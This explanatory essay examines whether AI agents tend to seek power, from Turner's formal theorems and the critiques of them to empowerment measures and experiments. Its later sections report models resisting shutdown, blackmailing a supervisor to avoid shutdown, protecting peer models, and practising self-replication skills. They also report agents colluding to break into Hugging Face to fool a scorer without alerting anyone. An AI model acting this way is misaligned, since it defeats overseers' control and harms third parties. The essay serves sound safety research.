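Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown. The other leads to a choice of three final states, and the agent stays forever in whichever one it enters. The agent is so far-sighted (γ is very close to 1) that only the reward in its final state matters. Nobody knows its goal, so each final state gets an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

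| | Shutdown branch | Larger branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 3 |
| Average best reward (POWER) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share of reward functions that favour the branch | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Empowerment at the start of the branch | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

One such random reward averages 1/2, and the best of *n* averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 3/4 for the three final states on the larger branch. The larger branch is also the best choice for 3/4 of reward functions, because each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward and three of them are on that branch.

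Both calculations give 3/4 only because rewards range from 0 to 1. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the larger branch would have a POWER of 7.5, but three quarters of reward functions would still favour it. Empowerment would not change either, since here it depends only on the number of final states.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem does not require rewards to be uniform or independent. Four different rewards, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of these, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. The same holds for any four different numbers, so three quarters of the rearrangements of any such reward function favour the larger branch. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements the *orbit* of the reward function.

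Their main theorem extends this count to larger worlds. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome can be a state the agent remains in or a cycle it repeats. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem has these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
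- The agent behaves optimally and cares only about its average reward in the long run.
- Swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one exactly.
- Neither set shares states with the agent's other long-run outcomes.

For any given state, then, most rearrangements make it best for the agent not to stay there forever. This applies to the middle of a room as well as to shutdown, but a robot can leave the middle of a room and cannot leave shutdown, so an optimal robot tends to avoid shutdown entirely. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once by running into a ghost or survive and reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Surviving is better under most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

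An action that increases POWER is not always the best one. In a small world described in the paper, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions, so an action that benefits a few of them a great deal can lead to higher POWER even if another action is better for most of them.

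POWER can also differ between two environments that have the same final states and give an agent the same empowerment. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors and then enters one of two rooms. In one building, each corridor leads to a different room. In another, each corridor leads to both. The robot's empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether it is calculated one or two steps ahead. But if the robot cares about corridors as well as rooms, it has more POWER in the second building, where it can combine the best corridor with the best room. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue for POWER, though they add that empowerment calculated over whole paths might also differ between the two environments. Here it would be 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second.

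They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. The theorem does not establish this, because it covers only a single agent. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

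Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality and assume only that changing an agent's settings can redirect it. These settings can be a reward function or any other input that determines what the agent does.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with an apple or with a cherry, and a setting assigns a value to each outcome. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* from death to fruit if some fixed swap, such as exchanging the values of death and the apple, turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit. If there are *n* such swaps and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to fruit as to death in every orbit, meaning every set of settings that rearrange the same values. In this example, *n* is two because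 death can exchange values with the apple or the cherry. If the values are 10, 5 and 0, death is the best outcome in two of the six arrangements and a fruit is best in the other four.

Many imperfect agents meet this condition. An agent that picks among the three outcomes at random escapes death two-thirds of the time, whatever its settings. A simple learning program that tries actions and then repeats the one that seemed best also qualifies, because with enough trials it will usually have found the best action. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings does not meet the condition.

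The result is about power-seeking only if the agent chooses between outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down kills the player. An agent with preferences over the actions themselves, regardless of where they lead, will choose one of the four deadly actions under most settings. The counting is the same as before, but here the larger set of actions ends the game. Turner and Tadepalli say this kind of retargetability seems less worrying, and also less useful in practice.

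Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of rewards could send its agents elsewhere. A method that explores a few more rooms will find a sword in addition to the first room's key. Its agent then stays in the first room if the key is worth more and leaves if the sword is, so swapping the two rewards redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the same applies outside games, and that the only reason the agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown was that they could not learn such complicated behaviour. Researchers have since run experiments on language-model agents to test whether later systems resist shutdown.

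### Do trained agents resemble random draws?

The theorems count goals, but those counts are a guide to how real agents behave only if training is about as likely to produce one rearrangement of a goal as another. Much of the philosophical criticism concerns that assumption.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for existential risk need the strongest claim, and Thorstad holds that the usual arguments do not establish it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because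 he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A defender of the theorem can answer that a reward function already includes everything the agent cares about. A person who would never rob a bank has a reward function that gives robbery a very low score. But the two sides can still disagree about how often training produces such reward functions.

The fork shows how much depends on this. Suppose training adds 0.5 to the reward for shutdown and changes nothing else. Shutdown is then the best outcome for about 73% of reward functions, up from 25%. The theorem still holds, because it also counts the rearrangements that give the bonus to one of the other states. A designer who deliberately put the bonus on shutdown would have no reason to give those equal weight. (An agent with this bonus would shut itself down unasked, so a useful version would reward only shutdowns that people request.)

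Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The example also supports them, because the more an agent can do, the stronger its preference for accepting shutdown has to be. If the larger branch had a thousand final states instead of three, the same bonus would make shutdown best for only about half of reward functions.

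#### How far off the goals would have to be

Thorstad accepts that designers will make mistakes. An agent that valued green tea slightly too highly would already be misaligned, meaning that its goals are not quite what people would want. But the strongest claim requires an agent that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that values some other goal so highly that it outweighs the harm.

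The known examples of mistaken goals are milder than that. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such mistakes occur mostly in very simple systems, and that language models understand human morality well enough to avoid them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for research, and said its goal was to save lives and reduce suffering.

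That conversation is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do after long training on a task, when nobody is asking about ethics. A system could also know that its designers would object to an action and take it anyway. Researchers therefore have to observe what agents do when they have the opportunity to take such actions.

Thorstad's criticism is also aimed at the argument for catastrophe, and does not rule out smaller problems. An agent could disable its off switch to finish an afternoon's work without wanting to rule anybody, if being switched off would interfere with its goal and it had too little concern for the person at the switch.

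#### When power is hard to compare

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) also starts from an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

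His conclusion overlaps with the theorem, since a preference for having more choices later is much of what Turner and colleagues mean by seeking power. They differ on whether this preference extends to power in the everyday sense, such as money, computers or influence over people. That depends on how the world works, particularly on whether having more resources makes more outcomes possible without ruling out others.

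Tarsney says that Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that convergent power-seeking lacks support, and do not claim to refute it. He also agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow, because they assume particular kinds of goals, such as maximising a sum of rewards over time, and particular kinds of environments. His own analysis allows any ranking of final outcomes and represents the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. He then asks what a rational agent would do if its goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other.

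He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this may not help much in predicting behaviour. In many situations, nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose one door gives the agent a choice between two outcomes. A second door leads to a coin toss, which gives the agent either a choice of ten outcomes or a single fixed outcome. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the second door is better on average, at 0.70 against 0.67. If each outcome instead has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, the first door is better, at 0.99 against 0.95. Neither assumption favours any particular outcome, but they rank the doors differently.

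According to Tarsney, the prediction that agents will seek power becomes more reliable when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. If power lets an agent bring about everything it could have brought about otherwise, and more, the agent is at least as well off whatever its goal. The argument is therefore stronger for the extreme cases that worry people most than for the modest choices that present-day agents usually face. Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train away such tendencies.

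#### Turner's own doubts

Turner came to doubt that a reward function describes what a trained agent wants. In a 2022 post, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, does not necessarily produce agents that try to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards change the network during training, and so affect how it behaves in new situations, but don't ensure that it will keep maximising reward there. A robot rewarded for clean floors might learn to want clean floors, or it might only learn a habit of sweeping every morning, which would give it no reason to resist being switched off overnight.

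This weakens the original theorem more than the later one, because retargetability does not require the agent to pursue its reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would still train different internal goals into a capable agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change what that person cares about. If so, changing the rewards could redirect the trained agent, and the count of settings would apply to the training process as a whole. To establish this, someone would have to show that exchanging rewards in a real training process turns agents that accept shutdown into agents that avoid it, often enough for the count to hold.

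Real training is therefore not a random draw, so the three quarters in the example is not an estimate of the probability that an AI system will resist shutdown. The theorems are more useful as a warning about what to expect when designers don't know which goals they have produced. They also suggest that the agents to watch most closely are those that choose by long-term outcomes and can reach many outcomes.

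### Control as an end

A pure empowerment-maximiser seeks control without needing a random draw, because its designers made control its only goal. In a version of the fork example, the agent can also wait at the junction from which the three final states branch off. An agent with an ordinary goal might pass through the junction and enter whichever final state it prefers, even though it then has no options left. A pure empowerment-maximiser looking one step ahead would stay at the junction, because it has four options there, or 2 bits, and would have none in any of the final states.

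Such an agent keeps its options but never has a reason to use them. It values money but spends it only when the purchase lets it do more than the money did. It doesn't care whether it uses a laboratory to make medicines or poisons, but it would rather be able to make both than only one. No event counts as finishing its task, so it never reaches a point where it can stop and give up control.

A pure empowerment-maximiser can also keep gaining from more control long after an agent with an ordinary goal has enough. With a thousand final states and uniform rewards, POWER is already 0.999 out of a possible 1, and increasing the number of states to a million adds less than 0.001. The same increase doubles empowerment, from about 10 to about 20 bits. An agent with an ordinary goal would therefore make little effort to gain the extra states, whereas a pure empowerment-maximiser would value them as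 much as the first thousand.

If such an agent has a short horizon, it won't start a long effort to gain control unless each early step also increases its options. It would still disable a stop button within reach, as in the earlier example.

An agent could also value things other than control for their own sake. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares empowerment with the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent tries to take as varied a path as it can through its possible actions and states. Such an agent avoids death because death would end that variety. But it uses its options and may even seek out unpredictable situations, whereas a pure empowerment-maximiser would keep its options in reserve and avoid unpredictability.

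### Agents that rebuilt their surroundings

An agent can increase its options by moving to a better place or by changing its surroundings. Salge and colleagues studied how an agent might change its surroundings in a simulated world of blocks inspired by the video game *Minecraft*. On each turn the agent could move, pick up or put down a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. For every possible action, the program simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted how many different locations the agent reached. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

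The researchers gave three agents the same rule but different bodies, and placed each alone in a small world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. After 1,000 turns, the results looked quite different:

- The climbing agent could step up one block at a time. It dug into the ground and used the earth to build something like a staircase to the upper levels.
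- The flying agent had no use for earth, which only got in its way. It cleared the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, often leaving the corners standing.
- The agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got back out of a hole.

An observer could have worked out from the blocks alone how each agent moved. The researchers also calculated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same position. The climbing agent and the flying agent had each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. While the climbing agent was building, the empowerment that the flying agent would have had in its position varied wildly and was sometimes high by accident.

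Salge and colleagues compare this to beavers building dams and people building stairs, and present it as a sign of intelligence. But a drive for empowerment could also harm others without any hostility. The flying agent removed the earth that a climbing agent would have needed, because its calculation did not include a climbing agent. Another agent with a similar body could have benefited from the changes, just as anyone who can climb stairs benefits from a staircase. People and robots often have different bodies and needs, so a robot that rearranged a building to suit itself might make it worse for the residents.

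In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and touching it killed the agent. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, laid it across the stream and walked over to the larger side. At each turn it took the action that gave it the most options, without planning to cross, and carrying a block near the stream gave it more options than not carrying one. An observer could easily think the agent was working towards a goal.

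In a third experiment, lava spread over the ground. Some agents built a small island, others dug tunnels and covered the entrance, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All started from the same position and differed only in the random sequences they sampled. A designer who knew the agent's goal exactly could not have predicted which structure it would build.

The experiments are limited evidence about more capable agents. Each agent was alone in a tiny, predictable world and had a perfect model of it. The program counted only the agent's own possible locations, so blocks mattered to an agent only when they affected where it could go. The researchers leave experiments with several agents in the same world to future work.

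### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

Agents may seek control as an end even when their designers did not choose that objective. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises a form of empowerment. They claim that its power-seeking follows directly from this, as well as from the usefulness of power for getting reward.

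The ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a mathematical model of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives each a weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning. It keeps a set of policies (rules for choosing actions), predicts its own future actions from a weighted mixture of them, and updates the weights as it acts. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI.

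Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that is meant to draw this mixture, ζ, towards the optimal policy, π\*. They then derive the equation

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ *D*(π\* ‖ ζ)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if ζ gives every action the same probability as π\* does and positive otherwise. The sum runs over the steps of the horizon. They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and *D* falls to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

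This does not establish that the agent gains control. The left-hand side, variational empowerment, is a lower bound on the agent's empowerment, like the neural-network estimates described earlier. When *D* falls, the bound rises towards the empowerment, but the empowerment itself stays the same. For example, a robot lying in pieces has an empowerment of zero. If *D* is 0.5 bits, its variational empowerment is −0.5 bits. Learning could raise this to zero, the maximum for that state, but the robot would still be unable to do anything.

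Another problem is that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, but later in the derivation Hayashi and Takahashi set the probabilities of its actions equal to the optimal policy, which describes what it will do. In a predictable world, an optimal agent that always takes the same best action conveys zero bits through its choice, however many alternatives it has.

They also measure how well one can infer the agent's actions from its later history, but they define that history to include the actions. One can therefore read the actions from the history whether or not they affected the world. The same problem arises when a robot's sensors record its own commands.

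Equal performance does not guarantee that *D* is zero either. Suppose going left and going right are equally good, π\* always goes left, and ζ gives each a probability of one half. The two policies earn the same reward, but *D* is 1 bit. The added term is also optional. Without it, the method reduces to the original Self-AIXI, and the argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance does not involve empowerment.

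Their other argument relies on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions by minimising expected free energy. This quantity combines the agent's preferences with the information it expects to gain. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that AIXI's planning is equivalent to minimising it, and therefore includes a drive to reduce uncertainty. Kiefer explains that minimising expected free energy without the preferences is close to maximising empowerment, and cites an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case in which all policies are equally risky. That case does not describe a reward-maximising agent, whose preferences distinguish one policy from another.

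The fork is a counterexample to the stronger conclusion. Suppose shutdown has the highest reward of the four final states, and AIXI predicts this correctly. It will then choose shutdown and end up with an empowerment of zero. If one of the other three states has the highest reward, AIXI will take the larger branch, but only because that state is there. In a world where power leads to reward, AIXI may seek a great deal of power as a means to that reward.

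Hayashi and Takahashi are right that an agent can also seek control for its own sake, as the agents in the block world did. They describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, which goes to the one where it has more control. An agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment would do that even if the extra control never increased its reward. In their account, designers could reduce such a bonus over time so that reward eventually dominates. Any remaining power-seeking would then depend on the reward.

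## Control-seeking in language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page or the output of a command, and replies with an action, such as a click or another command. A surrounding program carries out the action and shows the model the result. Researchers have measured how much control these agents have, tested whether they accept being shut down, and investigated incidents in which agents went far beyond their assigned tasks.

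Much of this evidence has more than one possible explanation. An agent that avoids a shutdown may value control for its own sake, need to keep running to finish its task, or have misunderstood what its user wanted.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Counting outcomes works on a grid but fails with text, because many different sentences can describe the same state. A program that compares sentences letter by letter would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different places.

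Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, deal with this problem using a method called EELMA. It estimates *effective* empowerment, which is the information that the agent's choices carry in practice, rather than the most they could carry. For a state *s*, an action *a* and a later state *s′*, the quantity is

*E* = average of log₂ [*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s′* | *s*)]

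Only the top probability takes the action into account. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

Suppose an agent types the right password for a website in half of its attempts, and the administrator's page opens if and only if the password is right. Knowing that the agent typed the right password raises the probability that the page opens from one half to one, which counts as 1 bit.

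EELMA has to learn these ratios from examples:

1. Agents work on many tasks while a program records everything they read and do.
2. From these records, the program draws sets of three items, each consisting of an observation, the action that followed, and an observation from later in the same run.
3. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers. Further training adjusts these numbers so that different descriptions of the same state come out close together.
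4. Neural networks learn to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. They do this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well.
5. The program subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the difference over the records.

If knowing the action makes it much easier to recognise what came later, the action probably had a large effect. The networks' inputs never include the task's goal or reward, although the agents have goals while the program records them.

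Each score relates to a lower bound on information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It is sometimes negative, even though true mutual information never is.

#### Agreement with direct calculation

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of two games small enough for direct calculation. One was a 5-by-5 grid with boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks and three rods, it has 81 possible arrangements.

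EELMA ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). On the grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one surrounded by boxes it could push scored highest. This ordering matches the earlier results for robots and boxes.

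The researchers then had a language model reword the description of each state. The direct calculation, which treated every new wording as a new state, now had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They report errors of only 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. However, an appendix gives EELMA's average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi as 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295. An average that is wrong by 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13, so the claim that rewording does little harm to EELMA's accuracy is better supported for the grid than for the Tower of Hanoi.

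#### Does more empowerment mean more success?

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a general measure of an agent's ability, so that evaluators would not have to write goals and scoring rules for every test. In the two games, it rose and fell with the agents' average reward. Removing the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, for example, lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

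They also tried two settings that were more realistic. WebArena contains working copies of websites, on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The researchers ran four models on four sites. On three sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, although four models are too few to give strong evidence. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that agents could already navigate that site and failed because they reasoned badly about prices.

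The correlation across all 16 combinations of model and site was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, reached at most 0.16.

The other setting, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents that use software tools. Three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model worked on airline and shop tasks. On the airline tasks, the larger models had more empowerment and succeeded more often. On the shop tasks, where all three succeeded less than 8% of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment because they kept making up invalid commands, each of which produced a different but useless error message.

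One Qwen model also scored unexpectedly high on WebArena's copy of Reddit. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues think this inflated the score, since the agent was failing its tasks. The score was a misleading measure of ability, but the agent could reach more pages than its designers intended. It may not have left on purpose, as the researchers describe the visits as a sign that it confused the copy with the original.

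#### The login test

To study power-seeking, researchers removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop administration site. An agent had to find a username and password before it could do any of the 182 tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, logged in on 137 of them when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 attempts. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed every time.

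Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Almost all the reliable difference came from the password, which makes sense because a username alone does not give access. EELMA thus identified logging in as an action that greatly extended the agent's control, although nobody had labelled it as important.

The test does not show that the agent was seeking power, because its instructions told it where to find the passwords and it could not do its job without them. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment "does not necessarily mean that the agent is power-seeking". They suggest using EELMA for a first screening, after which someone would have to examine why the agent took the action.

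Screening could also miss the agents that seek control most consistently. Effective empowerment depends on variation in what an agent does, so an agent that typed the right password every time would score zero bits for doing so, less than an agent that typed it half the time.

### Do models accept being shut down?

Shutdown tests measure how well people can control an agent. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the most comprehensive one so far, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

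Researchers asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next time it ran the command, a script would start and shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The researchers then tried clearer instructions:

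| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives only Grok 4's results for the two stronger instructions.)

If a model had a strong drive for control as an end in itself, its behavior should depend less on how a request is worded. The results are still somewhat concerning, because Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs under the second instruction, which most people would consider clear.

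#### The ambiguity explanation

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the same test. The researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's own models, wrote while working, and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

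According to Thorstad, the DeepMind team also ended the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance also ended when the team explained that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. An agent trying to preserve itself should have resisted harder after learning this. However, the prompt also asked for compliance, so the result shows only that any drive for self-preservation was too weak to override the request.

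The word "ambiguity" covers two explanations for why a model resists shutdown. The model may not have understood that it was supposed to let the shutdown happen, or it may have understood the warning and judged that finishing the problems mattered more. Telling it that shutdown has priority would stop the resistance in both cases, because this clarifies the request and changes what the model has been asked to achieve.

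If the model put the task first, it resisted for the same reason as Omohundro's chess program. This behaviour is easier to correct than a general drive to survive, because the goal came from the user's instructions and the user could change it, but the model was still seeking control as a means of completing the task.

Variations on the test could separate the possible motives. In the simplest cases, the predictions are:

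| Change to the test | Control as an end | Means to the task | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the last problem | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| The prompt explains the request but leaves its priority open | Resists | Resists | Accepts |
| The prompt puts shutdown above the task | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |

The published clarifications mostly resemble the last change, so they are good evidence that the models weren't seeking control as an end in these tests. They don't show whether the models misread the instruction or gave the task too much weight. The clarification that explains how to comply is closest to the middle row, but the DeepMind team combined it with a stronger request to comply.

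None of this shows what a model would do for a goal it acquired in training rather than from a prompt. Researchers could train a model to care about some outcome, give it no instruction to finish anything, and then ask it to shut down when shutting down would prevent that outcome. If it resisted, rewriting the user's prompt might not solve the problem.

#### How far the results go

Thorstad accepts that the Palisade experiment is some evidence that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. He does not think it is much evidence about situations in which an agent is about to cause a catastrophe, because the models were doing mathematics, their resistance harmed nobody, and the experiment was a single study of a single task. He adds that the problem was largely with Grok 4, and that the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

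His last point holds only for runs where the prompt asked for compliance. Without that request, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Users do not usually tell an agent how to handle a shutdown they have not thought of, so the original runs may be more realistic.

Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. An unclear instruction is a poor explanation for blackmail, but the threat alone does not show whether the model was trying to continue its work or to continue existing. Researchers could test this by telling the model that its replacement will do the same work equally well.

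Models may also act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California call this "peer preservation", and that it became more common when a model had information about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. In either case, a model could resist people's control without seeking more control for itself.

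### The skills needed for self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop, since switching off one machine would leave the copies running. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined four skills needed for self-replication: getting money and computing resources, obtaining the model's own files, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running.

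AISI tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models did well at renting computers and writing programs that spread copies of themselves, but badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies of the models that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

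Those models are now well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores also don't measure motive, because the researchers asked the models to do these things. A model could pass every part of the test without being inclined to copy itself, or be inclined to and fail for lack of skill.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of why they did it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

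The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program using one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. They began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

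The agents had worked out early how to produce the flags without using the flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their runs and reject flags obtained improperly. OpenAI had not included such a check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would contain clues.

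#### What the agents were after

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each gave. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details more generally | 66 |
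| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the attacks seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding or reaching the scorer. Another 30% or so seemed to be aimed mainly at finding solutions or records, which the agents may also have wanted as a source of information about the scorer. METR therefore concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

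This is what one would expect if control was a means to a passing score. Login details and server access were useful because they might lead to the scorer. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the target programs. It seemed to stop pursuing this when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so METR could not be sure why.

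#### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents' own scores do not explain all of their behavior. Many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail. One had a large part of its computing budget left when others urged it to end its run to gather information for the group. It hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that the sacrifice was "rational" because its own prospects were already poor.

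A pure empowerment-maximiser would not have ended its own run, because doing so reduces its empowerment to zero. These cases are strong evidence that the agents were not seeking control for themselves as an end. In their reasoning, many of the agents expressed a wish to help other agents, which is consistent with what they did. The cases somewhat resemble peer preservation, except that here the agents were helping one another cheat.

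An agent could also value the *group's* control for its own sake, even if it is willing to give up its own run. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure and login details, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to their peers. By 13 July, agents had obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system for storing software. METR does not know whether they used it. Almost any kind of access might eventually have helped with the scorer, so it is hard to tell from the record whether the agents wanted control or were in the habit of collecting whatever might be useful.

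#### Did they misunderstand?

The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw. METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many acknowledged that it was not. One explained its decision to go ahead this way: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what agents did. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting people, and none of those agents did.

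It is more plausible that the agents misunderstood whose instructions counted. Agents on the message board gave one another assignments, and a quarter of the agents in the sample joined the attack at least partly because of such an assignment. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have also collaborated here, where OpenAI had not authorised it, because of that training. METR did not investigate the training, so this explanation is a guess.

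All these findings depend on agents' written reasoning and on how other AI agents classified it. For most of the analysis, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out deliberate deception. METR also had no time to check the list of motives in detail. The difference between 97 and 21 is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

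### AISI's 122 runs

Later the same month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

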